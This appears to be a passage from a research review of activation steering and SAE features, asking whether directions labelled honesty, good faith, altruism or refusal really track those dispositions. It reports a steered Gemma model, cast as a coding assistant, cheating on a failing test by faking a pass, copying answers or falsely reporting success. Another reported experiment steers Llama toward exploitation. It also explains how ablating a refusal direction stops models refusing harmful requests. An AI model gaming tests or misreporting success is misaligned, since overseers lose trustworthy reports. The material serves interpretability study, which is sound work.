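| Paraphrased prompts | The effect depends on one particular wording |

Random directions are the weakest baseline, though they are the easiest to produce. A model's activations vary more in some directions than in others, and steering in a direction where they don't normally vary may have little effect on later layers. SAE features come from real activations, so they are a fairer comparison.

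Chojnacki's paper already includes part of this second comparison. It charts the gap in defection between adding and subtracting each feature that was active on the prompt. In both Gemma models the gaps centre near zero. In Llama 3, adding an arbitrary feature tends to produce slightly less defection than subtracting it. The baseline for judging the good-faith result is therefore somewhat below zero, and the most useful number would be the feature's rank among all the Llama features. Several features, across the models, changed the defection probability by more than 60 percentage points, which makes a 28-point change look less exceptional.

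Paraphrases matter because steering often depends on wording. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that vectors often work on new kinds of prompt but, for several concepts, fail after reasonable changes to the prompt. The moral-choice experiments in *Do No Harm* used features of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When the experimenters reversed the emphasis of a dilemma about harm, both the model's answers and its response to steering changed significantly. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) points out a general problem in the field: researchers mostly test steering methods on datasets made for those methods, where the methods do well.

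A paraphrase of the investment game could replace "projects" with "funds" or "plans", or describe the payoffs in a different order. It could also tell a story about two fishermen sharing a lake, but changing the setting would test more than wording, so it makes sense to start with the smaller changes. If the effect varies widely among prompts that mean the same thing, the average from one prompt is weak evidence about the model's attitude to fairness.

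### Making a model "honest" with lists of words

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) came close to producing something resembling a virtue with steering vectors made from words. They built the vectors from a guessing game in which the model reads a list of clues and has to name the word they point to. For "bank", the clues might be money, finance, teller and account, and for "treasury" they might be money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep both lists on the same subject. The researchers subtracted the activation at the end of the second list from the activation at the end of the first, and averaged the differences over many such pairs. The resulting vector pushes the model from "treasury" toward "bank".

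Wang and colleagues then applied the same method to behaviour, steering towards "honest" and away from "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each contrast, and about 165 passed the filters. The clues for "honest" included "actually", "no", "wrong", "however" and "mistaken", while those for "sycophantic" included "agree", "absolutely" and "brilliant". None of the lists contained an example of anyone being honest or dishonest.

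They added the combined vector to Llama 3.1 8B, gave the model 120 prompts in which a user makes a leading claim, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 2 for honesty. They also tried 100 prompts where the right response was to agree or simply help. On these prompts, a high score is bad because it means the model is objecting for no reason.

| Method | Leading claims (higher is better) | Reasonable prompts (lower is better) |
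|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Vector from multiple-choice answers | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Vector from word clues | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The vector might produce answers that look honest just by making the model start with "Actually", since a correction naturally follows that word. When asked whether it's true that lightning never strikes the same place twice, the steered model does begin with "Actually" and then correctly explains that lightning routinely does.

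But the results don't fit a uniform push on that word very well. The model steered with word clues still agrees when a user says that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, so its objections depend at least partly on whether the user is wrong. The multiple-choice vector was less selective and led the model to quibble with a user who thought clean drinking water was important for public health.

The word clues may work because the vector comes from a middle layer, after the model has read the whole list and arrived at a guess. Wang and colleagues compared this with a cruder vector for nouns, built by subtracting the model's input vectors for the words themselves, with no clues or context. On sentences that already called for the target word, it scored 0.43, compared with 1.28 for the clue-based vector, and it did far more damage to the fluency of the text. Given a sentence about the government moving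 its reserves, the crude "bank" vector produced the bank of a river. It carried the word but lost the intended sense. (The comparison is somewhat harsh, since input vectors belong at the start of the network and Wang and colleagues added them in the middle, although no other setting they tried worked well either.)

A word's identity therefore differs from how a model interprets it in context, and vectors that capture this interpretation can change behaviour fairly selectively. Wang and colleagues call their behavioural results preliminary, and they chose the clue words' targets by hand. Even so, the experiment makes it risky to infer from a change in apparent honesty that a vector came from the model's own disposition to be honest.

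It is less clear that lists of words would work for something as complicated as bargaining fairly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the activation differences used to build a vector point in similar directions, and concluded that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. "Bank" has a fairly stable meaning, but good faith in a negotiation might mean disclosing a defect in one case and keeping an unprofitable promise in another, and these may not have much in common inside a model.

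The multiple-choice method also has a precedent for the colour swap. Each contrast uses the same question twice, followed once by the letter of the honest answer and once by the other letter. In the examples Wang and colleagues print, the honest answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. Alternating the letters keeps a preference for one of them from dominating the average.

### The coffee feature that was active on "coffin"

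Researchers can use word clues to control some of what goes into a vector, but they don't have this control over an SAE feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on features in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in the good-faith experiment.

One feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee". It was active on "coffee shop", but also on "coffin", because both contain the token "coff". Ronge and colleagues then gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote about a coffin without steering and about a casket when they subtracted the feature, so the steering had removed the word but kept the meaning.

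A feature labeled "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on photographic exposure. A feature labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone.

By contrast, a coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues found in layer 18 was active on espresso and cappuccino, and on passages about coffee in German and Japanese. Adding it changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee. The two features' labels, "mentions of coffee and related terms" and "references to coffee", don't show which feature is which kind. Ronge and colleagues looked at selected examples, so their results don't show how common either kind is.

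Translation would be a good test for the good-faith feature too. German lawyers call the principle *Treu und Glauben*, roughly "loyalty and belief", which contains no word for "good". If the feature is active on the German phrase, and on English descriptions of fair dealing that never say "good faith", it probably detects more than those two words. Running the game in German would also replace " green" and " blue" with different tokens, which have different output vectors.

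### Reading a concept and writing a word

Even a feature that recognises good faith in every language might not produce good faith when a researcher adds it to the model. To separate input features from output features, Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores. The input score is high when the tokens on which a feature is most active overlap with the tokens it should promote according to the logit lens. For the output score, they steered strongly with the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and checked whether those promoted tokens became more likely.

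In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. *An Exploration of the J-Lens* gives a similar expectation for steering directions, with early ones carrying information about tokens, middle ones carrying abstract meaning, and late ones directly influencing the output words. The good-faith feature comes from layer 25 of 32, which is in the last third. If Llama 3 resembles Gemma 2 in this respect, features there mainly promote particular words, so the direct push on the colours is worth taking seriously.

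Steering with the few features that scored highly on both measures often made the model complete a set phrase. A feature for "contact" produced "lenses", and one for "long" produced "term". The good-faith feature looks similar, since its list contains words that follow "good". The prompt "your choice: project" has no such phrase to complete, so any effect on " green" and " blue" might be a by-product of a direction that usually does something else.

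Calculating the feature's output score would take minutes, but it would only show how well steering promotes the expected words. That is useful when the goal is to make a model talk about coffee. In the investment game, the two possible answers aren't words about good faith, so a feature could have or lack a real influence on the decision whether its score is high or low.

We might learn more by testing nearby features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the best way to steer is not to choose features purely by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. If the good-faith result reflects a concept, other features for honest dealing should also make the model more cooperative. We would still need to swap the colours, because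 nearby directions will also have similar dot products with v.

### Don't models learn concepts from words anyway?

One could reasonably object that a direction can represent good faith and still be closely linked to related words. A language model learns about good faith from how people use words in its training text, so a direction for good faith should be active on the phrase "good faith" and make words such as "honest" and "fair" more likely. The coffee feature makes the model write "coffee", and no one takes that as evidence that it isn't about coffee. A direction unconnected to any relevant words would be much harder to recognise as a concept.

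Models learn concepts from words, so some lexical overlap doesn't refute the conceptual reading. It matters which words overlap and whether the effect extends beyond them. A direction that is active on "good faith" but not on "she kept her side of the bargain" probably represents a phrase. If it is active on both, and in German too, it represents something more general.

The colours are different, because "green" is not part of the meaning of good faith. A direction for good faith should raise " green" only if the model has used the payoffs to identify green as the cooperative project. If it has, swapping the payoffs should make the same direction raise " blue".

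## Do directions for exploitation or generosity change choices elsewhere?

Directions for generosity can change a model's choices in games that weren't used to build them, and features for exploitation can change its answers to new workplace dilemmas. These results go beyond the good-faith experiment, which used a single game. But the names of the options, disruption to the model, or directions for moods can cause similar changes, so the results show less about honesty than the directions' labels suggest.

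### Cooperation tied to two words

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested different action labels, which Chojnacki did not. Its prisoner's dilemma calls the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". Three large Llama and Qwen models cooperated in all 50 rounds when they answered with only an action's name. They still cooperated when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but not when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". In 48 further games with random payoffs and neutral labels, no model settled into steady cooperation in any of the dilemmas.

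Llama 3 8B, the model in the good-faith experiment, nearly always defects in this game, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos got it to cooperate by steering it along a single direction. They built a difference-of-means vector at layer 22 and set how far the last token's activation extended along it. As they raised this value, the model shifted steadily from certain defection to near-certain cooperation.

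They also applied the logit lens after every layer. "Defect" leads through layer 23, "Cooperate" then climbs to 95% at layer 30, and the final layer lowers it to 39%. The good-faith feature enters at layer 25, during this climb. The late layers of this model can evidently favour a word strongly enough to decide the game, though this might not happen with "green" and "blue", which don't have the moral associations of "cooperate" and "defect".

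It is also hard to tell which choice reflects a model's disposition. Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered directly but defected in almost every round when it reasoned step by step first.

### Giving away money

Games in which the player answers with an amount of money use no action labels. The simplest is the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say.

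In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested difference-of-means vectors in Qwen 2.5-7B. For altruism, they collected answers to 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charity, volunteering and helping coworkers. The model answered each dilemma under five instructions that favoured helping others and five that favoured self-interest, and they built the vector from the activations at layer 20.

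The model gave away an average of $15 of its $100 without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. It also offered more in an ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing, and cooperated more often in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect extends beyond the everyday dilemmas used to produce the vector, but not very far, since charity and dictator games both involve giving things away.

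Subtracting the vector worked less well. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but at stronger negative values its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model, or strong steering may make the offers erratic.

A second vector, for forgiveness, sometimes had the wrong effect on choices. In a trust game, one player sends money, which triples on the way, and the other decides how much to return. When the other player had previously returned nothing, steering toward forgiveness made the model send less money, even though GPT-4.1-mini rated its answers as more forgiving. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence with small, careful investments of around $30.

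Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of other people. When the model predicted how much another player would give, the expectation vector changed its answer more than the altruism vector did. How generously a model acts and how generous it predicts others will be therefore seem to be partly separate. The good-faith feature could likewise make Llama more trusting without making it fairer.

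Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, with better controls. Their prompts differed in one word, which made the decision-maker generous or selfish. The model gave away 49% of its money under the generous prompt, 22% under the selfish one and 46% with neither word. The researchers kept the 2,048 features most strongly associated with the contrast between generous and selfish prompts, and transferred the strengths of those features from one prompt to the other.

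Most of the effect came from 328 features that are relatively active on tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. Setting these features to their "selfish" strengths under the generous prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to 328 features chosen at random from those with no clear link to either intuitive or multi-step tasks reduced it by only 0.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the features that did have such a link into one vector and used it without any persona in the prompt. In a trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when they added the vector and 2.8% when they subtracted it. The vector also had consistent effects in an ultimatum game and a game about contributing to a shared fund.

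Part of this effect could still come from making certain words more likely. These features promote words including "zero", "minimal", "split" and "equal", and "zero" is practically an answer in a dictator game. To check whether the vector simply changes numbers, Zhang and colleagues tried it on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers and found almost no change. That is reassuring, but the puzzles have correct answers, and a model that is confident of an answer needs a large push to change it. The amount to give a stranger has no correct answer, so a smaller push could change it. Asking the model to pick any number from 0 to 100 would be a harder test.

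In the ultimatum game, adding the vector raised the smallest offer that the model would accept. An altruist should accept less, because rejecting an offer also costs the other player money. This suggests that the direction needs a different name, since the result fits a preference for equal splits, or for larger numbers, better than altruism.

### A gender vector with no clear effect

Steering can also appear to work when it has probably had no effect. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play a dictator game with $20. The prompt varied the player's gender and age, whether the game allowed taking as well as giving, and whether the players would meet afterwards.

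Of 1,000 trials without steering, Ma analysed only the 571 in which the model worked out the final amounts correctly. The odds of transferring any money were 2.9 times as high when the game allowed only giving, and 2.3 times as high when the players would meet. They were 1.24 times as high for a female persona, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Ma then built a vector from the difference between female and male personas and removed its overlap with the other variables. Ma kept only the part of the remainder that lay along a "decision" direction, which separates giving $10 from giving nothing. Ma added this part at 61 strengths in each of 31 layers and re-estimated the effect of the female persona for each of the 1,891 combinations, using another 1,000 trials each time. The effect was significant in 320 combinations and positive in 315 of those, including at negative strengths.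 The effect was almost uncorrelated with steering strength.

These are roughly the numbers to expect if the steering did nothing. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18. If the true effect is always 0.21, about a fifth of the estimates will be significant by chance, and nearly all of those will be positive. Ma found 17%, of which 98% were positive. The number of usable trials also varied among the combinations with a standard deviation of 15.3, almost exactly the 15.4 that chance would produce. (The average was 615, well above the 571 in the unsteered run, but that leaves little room for an effect of steering strength.)

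The design may explain the lack of an effect. The gender vector had only a tiny component along the decision direction, so even a strength of 30 may have added very little. Ma's formula also adds the same vector for every persona, which should mainly change how often the model gives money overall, while Ma was measuring the gap between female and male personas.

### Exploitation in a larger model

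In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered the much larger Llama 3.3 70B toward what psychologists call the "Dark Triad" (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They had the model comment on 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative, exploitative person and once as a kind, ethical one, and looked for the SAE features whose activity differed most between the two. They used three, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

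For comparison, they searched the feature labels for words such as "Machiavellian" and "narcissistic", which produced three entirely different features.

The researchers measured behaviour with 12 short scenarios that they wrote themselves, such as whether to claim credit for a team's work. The model answered each with a digit from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean darker choices. A standard questionnaire measured how the model described itself on the same scale, and 20 moral dilemmas measured how often it endorsed causing harm. Half of the dilemmas offered a minor benefit in return for the harm, and half offered a major one.

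| Condition | Behaviour | Self-description | Harm for minor benefit | Harm for major benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrasted features, +0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrasted features, +0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrasted features, −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Features from label search, +0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

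The contrasted features raised the behaviour score, while those found by label search changed only the model's self-description. Berg and Lulla conclude that features chosen by label may affect what a model reports about itself without affecting what it does. If so, the same may be true of the good-faith feature.

Berg and Lulla's own results make the distinction less clear. The features from the label search raised endorsement of harm about as much as the contrasted features did. The behaviour scenarios are also fairly close to self-description, because the model only picks a digit and the system prompt presents the task as a personality questionnaire. They also chose the number of features and the steering strength partly by checking which settings raised the behaviour score. They seem to have done this only for the contrasted features, which would give those features an advantage.

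Subtracting the contrasted features barely changed the behaviour score, but it doubled the model's endorsement of harm for minor benefits and nearly doubled it for major ones, although it should have made the model kinder. Adding the features and subtracting them both raised the narcissism score. Perhaps any strong steering disrupts the model's usual answers to moral dilemmas, whatever the features represent. None of the conditions used random features to test this.

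In Berg and Lulla's figures, the three features separately raised the behaviour score by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which adds up to 0.85, and together they raised it by 0.77. The combined effect was therefore smaller than the sum of the separate effects, although Berg and Lulla report that it was larger. The features may still interact in individual scenarios, since a few answers changed only when all three were present.

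#### What does an effect size of 10.62 mean?

The change in the behaviour score has an effect size of 10.62, which sounds enormous. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

In psychology, a d of 0.8 usually counts as large, but the spread there is normally among different people, not among five runs of one model on the same 12 questions. These runs differ only because the software picks tokens at random, and they hardly differ, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09. If the software always picked the most likely token, the runs would be identical and d would be infinite. The Machiavellian prompt, which also had almost no spread, has a d of 107.

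The change is 0.77 points, about a fifth of the distance from 1 to 5. Four of the 12 scenarios rose by 1.4 to 2 points each and account for roughly three quarters of the change.

To predict what would happen in new scenarios, we need the spread among scenarios. The two deception scenarios didn't change. Even if the remaining six changed by the same amount, the 12 changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.75, giving an effect size of about 1. That would still be large, but it is based on a dozen scenarios rather than on the precision of five repeated runs.

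#### Did deception stay the same?

According to Berg and Lulla, steering made the model more exploitative but no more deceptive. In two of the 12 scenarios, the model could deceive someone, either by letting a colleague take the blame or by hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Its responses to both scored 1, the lowest possible, with and without steering. The researchers also used a sender-receiver game, in which the model sees how much two options pay each player and tells a trusting partner which one is better. Steering never changed its answers. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected honesty more than other virtues.

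The sender-receiver game can't support this, because the model gave the same answers even when the prompt told it to be "deeply Machiavellian". That prompt raised the behaviour score almost to its maximum, so a working test of deception would probably have detected a change. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended option B, which suggests that its recommendation doesn't depend on the payoffs. If so, whether it lies depends only on which option is better.

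The two scenarios about deception are more informative. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the 12 scenarios scored about 58 points out of 60. Even if the other ten all scored 5, these two must have averaged at least 4, so their scores can change. But a small change could have gone unnoticed. If steering had lowered the probability of answering "1" from 99.9% to 95%, five runs of both questions would still have produced only 1s about 60% of the time. Reading the probabilities directly, as Chojnacki did, would avoid this problem.

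The conclusion also depends on what counts as deception, because steering did make the model more accepting of some kinds. Its willingness to let a beneficial misunderstanding persist rose from 2 to 3.6, and to claim credit for a team's work from 2 to 4. Berg and Lulla classify these as exploitation and grandiosity, but both involve someone else's false belief. A person who profits from a misunderstanding they could easily correct is hardly acting in good faith. In the moral dilemmas, steering also led the model to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

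An earlier hackathon project, from 2025, reported features related to deception in the same Llama model when two agents played a prisoner's dilemma. Features such as "people falling for deception or trickery" were active almost regardless of the agents' strategies. This is weak evidence about the agents' intentions, because the prompt describes two people under arrest for a serious crime and a prosecutor who wants a confession. A story like that could easily activate such features even in an agent that always cooperates. In this version, betraying the partner also means confessing, which is arguably the more honest choice.

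### When calm makes a model cheat

If steering clearly changes how often a model cheats, how much this tells us about honesty depends on how specific the effect is. The effect is specific to honesty if honesty directions produce it and unrelated directions do not. A specific honesty direction should also have little effect on choices that don't involve honesty.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post by an independent researcher, describes a steering effect that isn't specific. It follows up *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions and how this affects its behaviour. The follow-up steered Gemma 2 2B with vectors built from pairs of stories that contrasted calm characters with desperate ones, and confident characters with anxious ones.

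The model plays a coding assistant making its eighth and last attempt to fix a failing test, under threat of replacement. It can try to solve the problem honestly or take a shortcut. The researcher collected about 50 answers per setting in three such scenarios and had Claude judge whether the model cheated.

| Available shortcut | No steering | Toward calm and confident | Away from calm and confident |
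|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that fakes a pass | 26% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| Report success to an outside service | 56% | 43% | – |

Calm and confidence have no obvious connection to honesty, yet steering toward or away from them changed the cheating rate over a range of 40 percentage points in the first scenario. A researcher who had found the opposite direction, labelled it "honesty" and tested it only in this scenario would have had an impressive result. The second scenario would have given them reason to doubt it, because steering in either direction reduced cheating there.

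The two emotion vectors also pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.88, where 1 is identical). They may mostly separate pleasant moods from unpleasant ones. An earlier pair, built from fewer stories, had a similarity of only 0.11, so the emotional labels are not very reliable either.

This is weak evidence for any particular effect of emotions. With 50 answers per setting, the rise from 26% to 44% is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the fall to 4% is clearer. Cheating was also hard to judge. In one set of unsteered answers to the first scenario, one Claude model classified 80% as cheating and another classified 33%. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with a language model.

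The same researcher built an "authorization" direction from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents acting with or without permission. Steering with it changed the cheating rate in seven of nine conditions. In the condition with the largest change, the rate was 65% without steering, 20% when the researcher subtracted the direction and 72% when the researcher added it. Success on a harmless control task stayed at 100%, so in that respect the direction was fairly specific.

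But steering may change what the model thinks is allowed rather than how honest it is. A model that thinks a shortcut is allowed has less reason to avoid it, even if it is no more willing to break rules. Similarly, an employee who uses a colleague's password because they think it is shared is not acting in bad faith.

Steering along one direction can also shift a model's activations along a perpendicular one. The researcher made the authorization direction perpendicular to the calm direction, but steering with it still shifted the activations for the resulting answers toward calm and confidence, each by about half as much as toward authorization. Steering also changes the words the model writes, and those words become input for the rest of the answer, which can introduce other concepts.

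The post also describes an SAE feature associated with cheating. Setting the feature to zero and setting it high each raised cheating by about 25 points. If the feature simply controlled cheating, the two changes should have had opposite effects. Disruption seems a likely explanation, as with Berg and Lulla's moral dilemmas.

A drop in cheating is stronger evidence that a direction represents honesty if few unrelated directions have the same effect. Suppose a direction has a 20% chance of representing honesty, and 90% of honesty directions would reduce cheating by at least 20 points. If this direction does so, and only 5% of unrelated directions would, the chance that it represents honesty rises to 82%. If 60% of unrelated directions would, the chance rises only to 27%. These percentages are invented, but researchers can measure how many unrelated directions have this effect. The environment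 feature had a larger effect than the good-faith feature in the same model and game, which suggests that the share may not be small.

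## What happens inside a model when the user seems to act in bad faith?

When a user states a harmful purpose, a chat model may give a wrong answer while representing the right one internally. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this effect in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to a refusal feature. This feature lowers the model's attention to harmful-looking text, which can include the right answer. These are early results, and Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

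### From 100% to 48.1%

The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each and paired every question with a statement of harmful intent. In an invented example, the user writes "I want to poison my neighbour" and then asks which mushroom is deadly, (A) the button mushroom or (B) the death cap. Without the statements, Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly. With them, it answered 62 (48.1%) correctly and picked the wrong letter for the other 67.

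A score of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give, whereas a model that reliably withheld the answer would score close to zero. The average doesn't show whether Haiku was undecided on every question or confidently wrong on half of them. The probabilities of the two letters for each question would show which.

The harmful statement mostly did not make the model believe the wrong answer, as far as one feature can indicate belief. Goel and colleagues used a feature that is normally active on correct answers, taken from a crosscoder, a dictionary similar to an SAE's. The harmful statement made the feature less active on the correct answer, but in 93% of cases the feature was still more active there than on the wrong answer.

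Under harm pressure, something interfered with the model's attention to the answer options. Models answer multiple-choice questions partly through attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads normally attend most to the correct option and bring its letter forward, but under harm pressure they often attended most to the wrong one. If the model had selected the right answer as usual and a late layer had then switched it, these heads would still have attended most to the correct option.

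### How a refusal feature moves attention

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which is the dot product of a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from the earlier one. A softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention. The head computes both vectors from activations, and activations are roughly sums of features, so the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

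score(t) ≈ Σ qᵢ · kⱼ(t) · mᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, kⱼ(t) is the strength of feature j at the earlier token t, and mᵢⱼ is a fixed number for that pair of features in that head. A positive mᵢⱼ increases the head's attention to token t, and a negative mᵢⱼ reduces it.

Normally, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer is active at the current token and pairs positively with the "correct answer" feature on the right option. The harmful statement brings in a second pair. One member is a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", because in ordinary conversations it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It pairs negatively with features that detect harm in the earlier text. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

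| Contribution to the score | Death cap (correct) | Button mushroom (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Harm | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Without the harm contribution, the death cap gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention as the button mushroom. With it, the ratio falls to e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74, and the wrong letter tends to be passed on. Subtracting the same amount from both options' attention scores would leave the ratio unchanged, so this account works only if the correct option looks more harmful than the wrong one.

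The negative pairing was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in one of these heads. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, so the head doesn't seem to avoid answers for being correct. A deliberate strategy of finding the truth in order to withhold it is therefore less likely, at least in this part of the model.

Subtracting the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Subtracting it only from the queries of some heads in the middle layers had the same result. This narrower change is better evidence for the mechanism because it leaves the feature in place for the rest of the model. If steering had worked by making the model less cautious in general, changing a few queries shouldn't have been enough.

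Steering the harm features worked less well. Subtracting a harm-detection feature from the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Perhaps several features detect harm, so removing one leaves the others in place, while adding one is enough to make the wrong option look worse. The dictionary also does not capture all of the activations, and the missing part interacts with the refusal feature in ways the researchers have not worked out.

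### What the letters rule out, and what they don't

The design avoids a weakness of the investment game, where a push toward the word " green" can't be told apart from a push toward cooperation. "A" and "B" have no moral meaning, and there is no obvious reason why a refusal feature would promote one over the other. If each letter is correct about half the time, always pushing toward one of them would give about 50% accuracy, not 93%.

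The harmful statements might instead make Haiku answer "A" every time, which would also lower accuracy to about half. Any steering that removed this habit would then restore accuracy. The attention results make this explanation unlikely. Asking every question with the answer options in both orders, much like swapping the colours, would settle the matter.

The wording of the harmful statement is a bigger problem. "I want to poison my neighbour" contains "poison", and the harm features may respond to that word rather than to the user's purpose. Single words can have large effects on refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) inserted harm-related words that had nothing to do with the request into prompts for eight chat models. Adding such a word to the end of each of 130 prompts that all eight had previously answered raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage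 points, depending on the model.

The same researchers also took innocent prompts that the models refused and replaced one word in each with a harmless-sounding synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, although the requests still meant the same thing. Replacing a word that mattered little to the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

However, a word can also trigger a refusal through its meaning. When Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita appended the words with the strongest effect to harmless prompts, the model treated the extra word as part of the request in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. It may have misread what the user wanted and then refused for an understandable reason.

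The next experiment on Haiku would vary the user's wording and purpose separately. "I want to make sure my neighbour never wakes up" states a harmful purpose in ordinary words, while "I answer calls for a poison helpline" uses a word associated with harm but states a good purpose. If only the first sentence reduced accuracy, the features would probably be tracking something closer to intent.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

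Haiku's harm features and its refusal feature have different functions, and other research separates harm from refusal more directly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one difference-of-means direction largely stops chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. A model can refuse a request it represents as harmless or accept one it represents as harmful, so this direction is not necessarily the model's judgement that a request is harmful.

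Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal inside a model by studying harmful requests that it accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

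This suggests that the earlier position mainly reflects harmfulness and the later one mainly reflects refusal. Zhao and colleagues note that the later position could also reflect harmfulness, with the model having misclassified the request by then. To test this, they built a direction from each position. In Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but adding either one to harmless requests made the model refuse them, so refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish the directions.

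#### When "No" means harmless

The researchers then changed what the usual refusal words meant. After describing what the user wanted, the prompt asked: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'". "Certainly", which would normally begin a helpful reply, now meant that the request was harmful. The results followed this pattern:

| The user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
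|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

The cake example is little evidence about the refusal direction, because a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb example is more informative, because adding the refusal direction makes the model deny that the request could cause harm. If the direction represented a judgment that the request is harmful, adding it should do the opposite. It seems to promote the answer "No" regardless of what that answer means.

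A reader on LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. In their reply, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may only elicit words associated with refusal. If so, calling it a "refusal direction" overstates what it does.

Steering a model along the harmfulness direction makes it refuse ordinary harmless requests but answer "Certainly" to the reversed question, so the direction can't just be a constant push toward refusal words.

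*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports mixed results for the reversed question. A harm direction changed 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test on Llama, with vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison, it changed none and shifted the model toward "safe". The separation may hold only in some models, or the method may need careful tuning.

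The reversed question also controls only for the wording of the answer. The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, which use different vocabulary, so it could represent dangerous-sounding language rather than harmfulness. A model that detected such language would also reasonably answer "Certainly".

*False Sense of Security* (2025) shows how often probes that detect malicious requests can misclassify harmless ones. Its experiments replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the sentence structure. In one group of tests, accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37%, so the probes still flagged most of the harmless versions.

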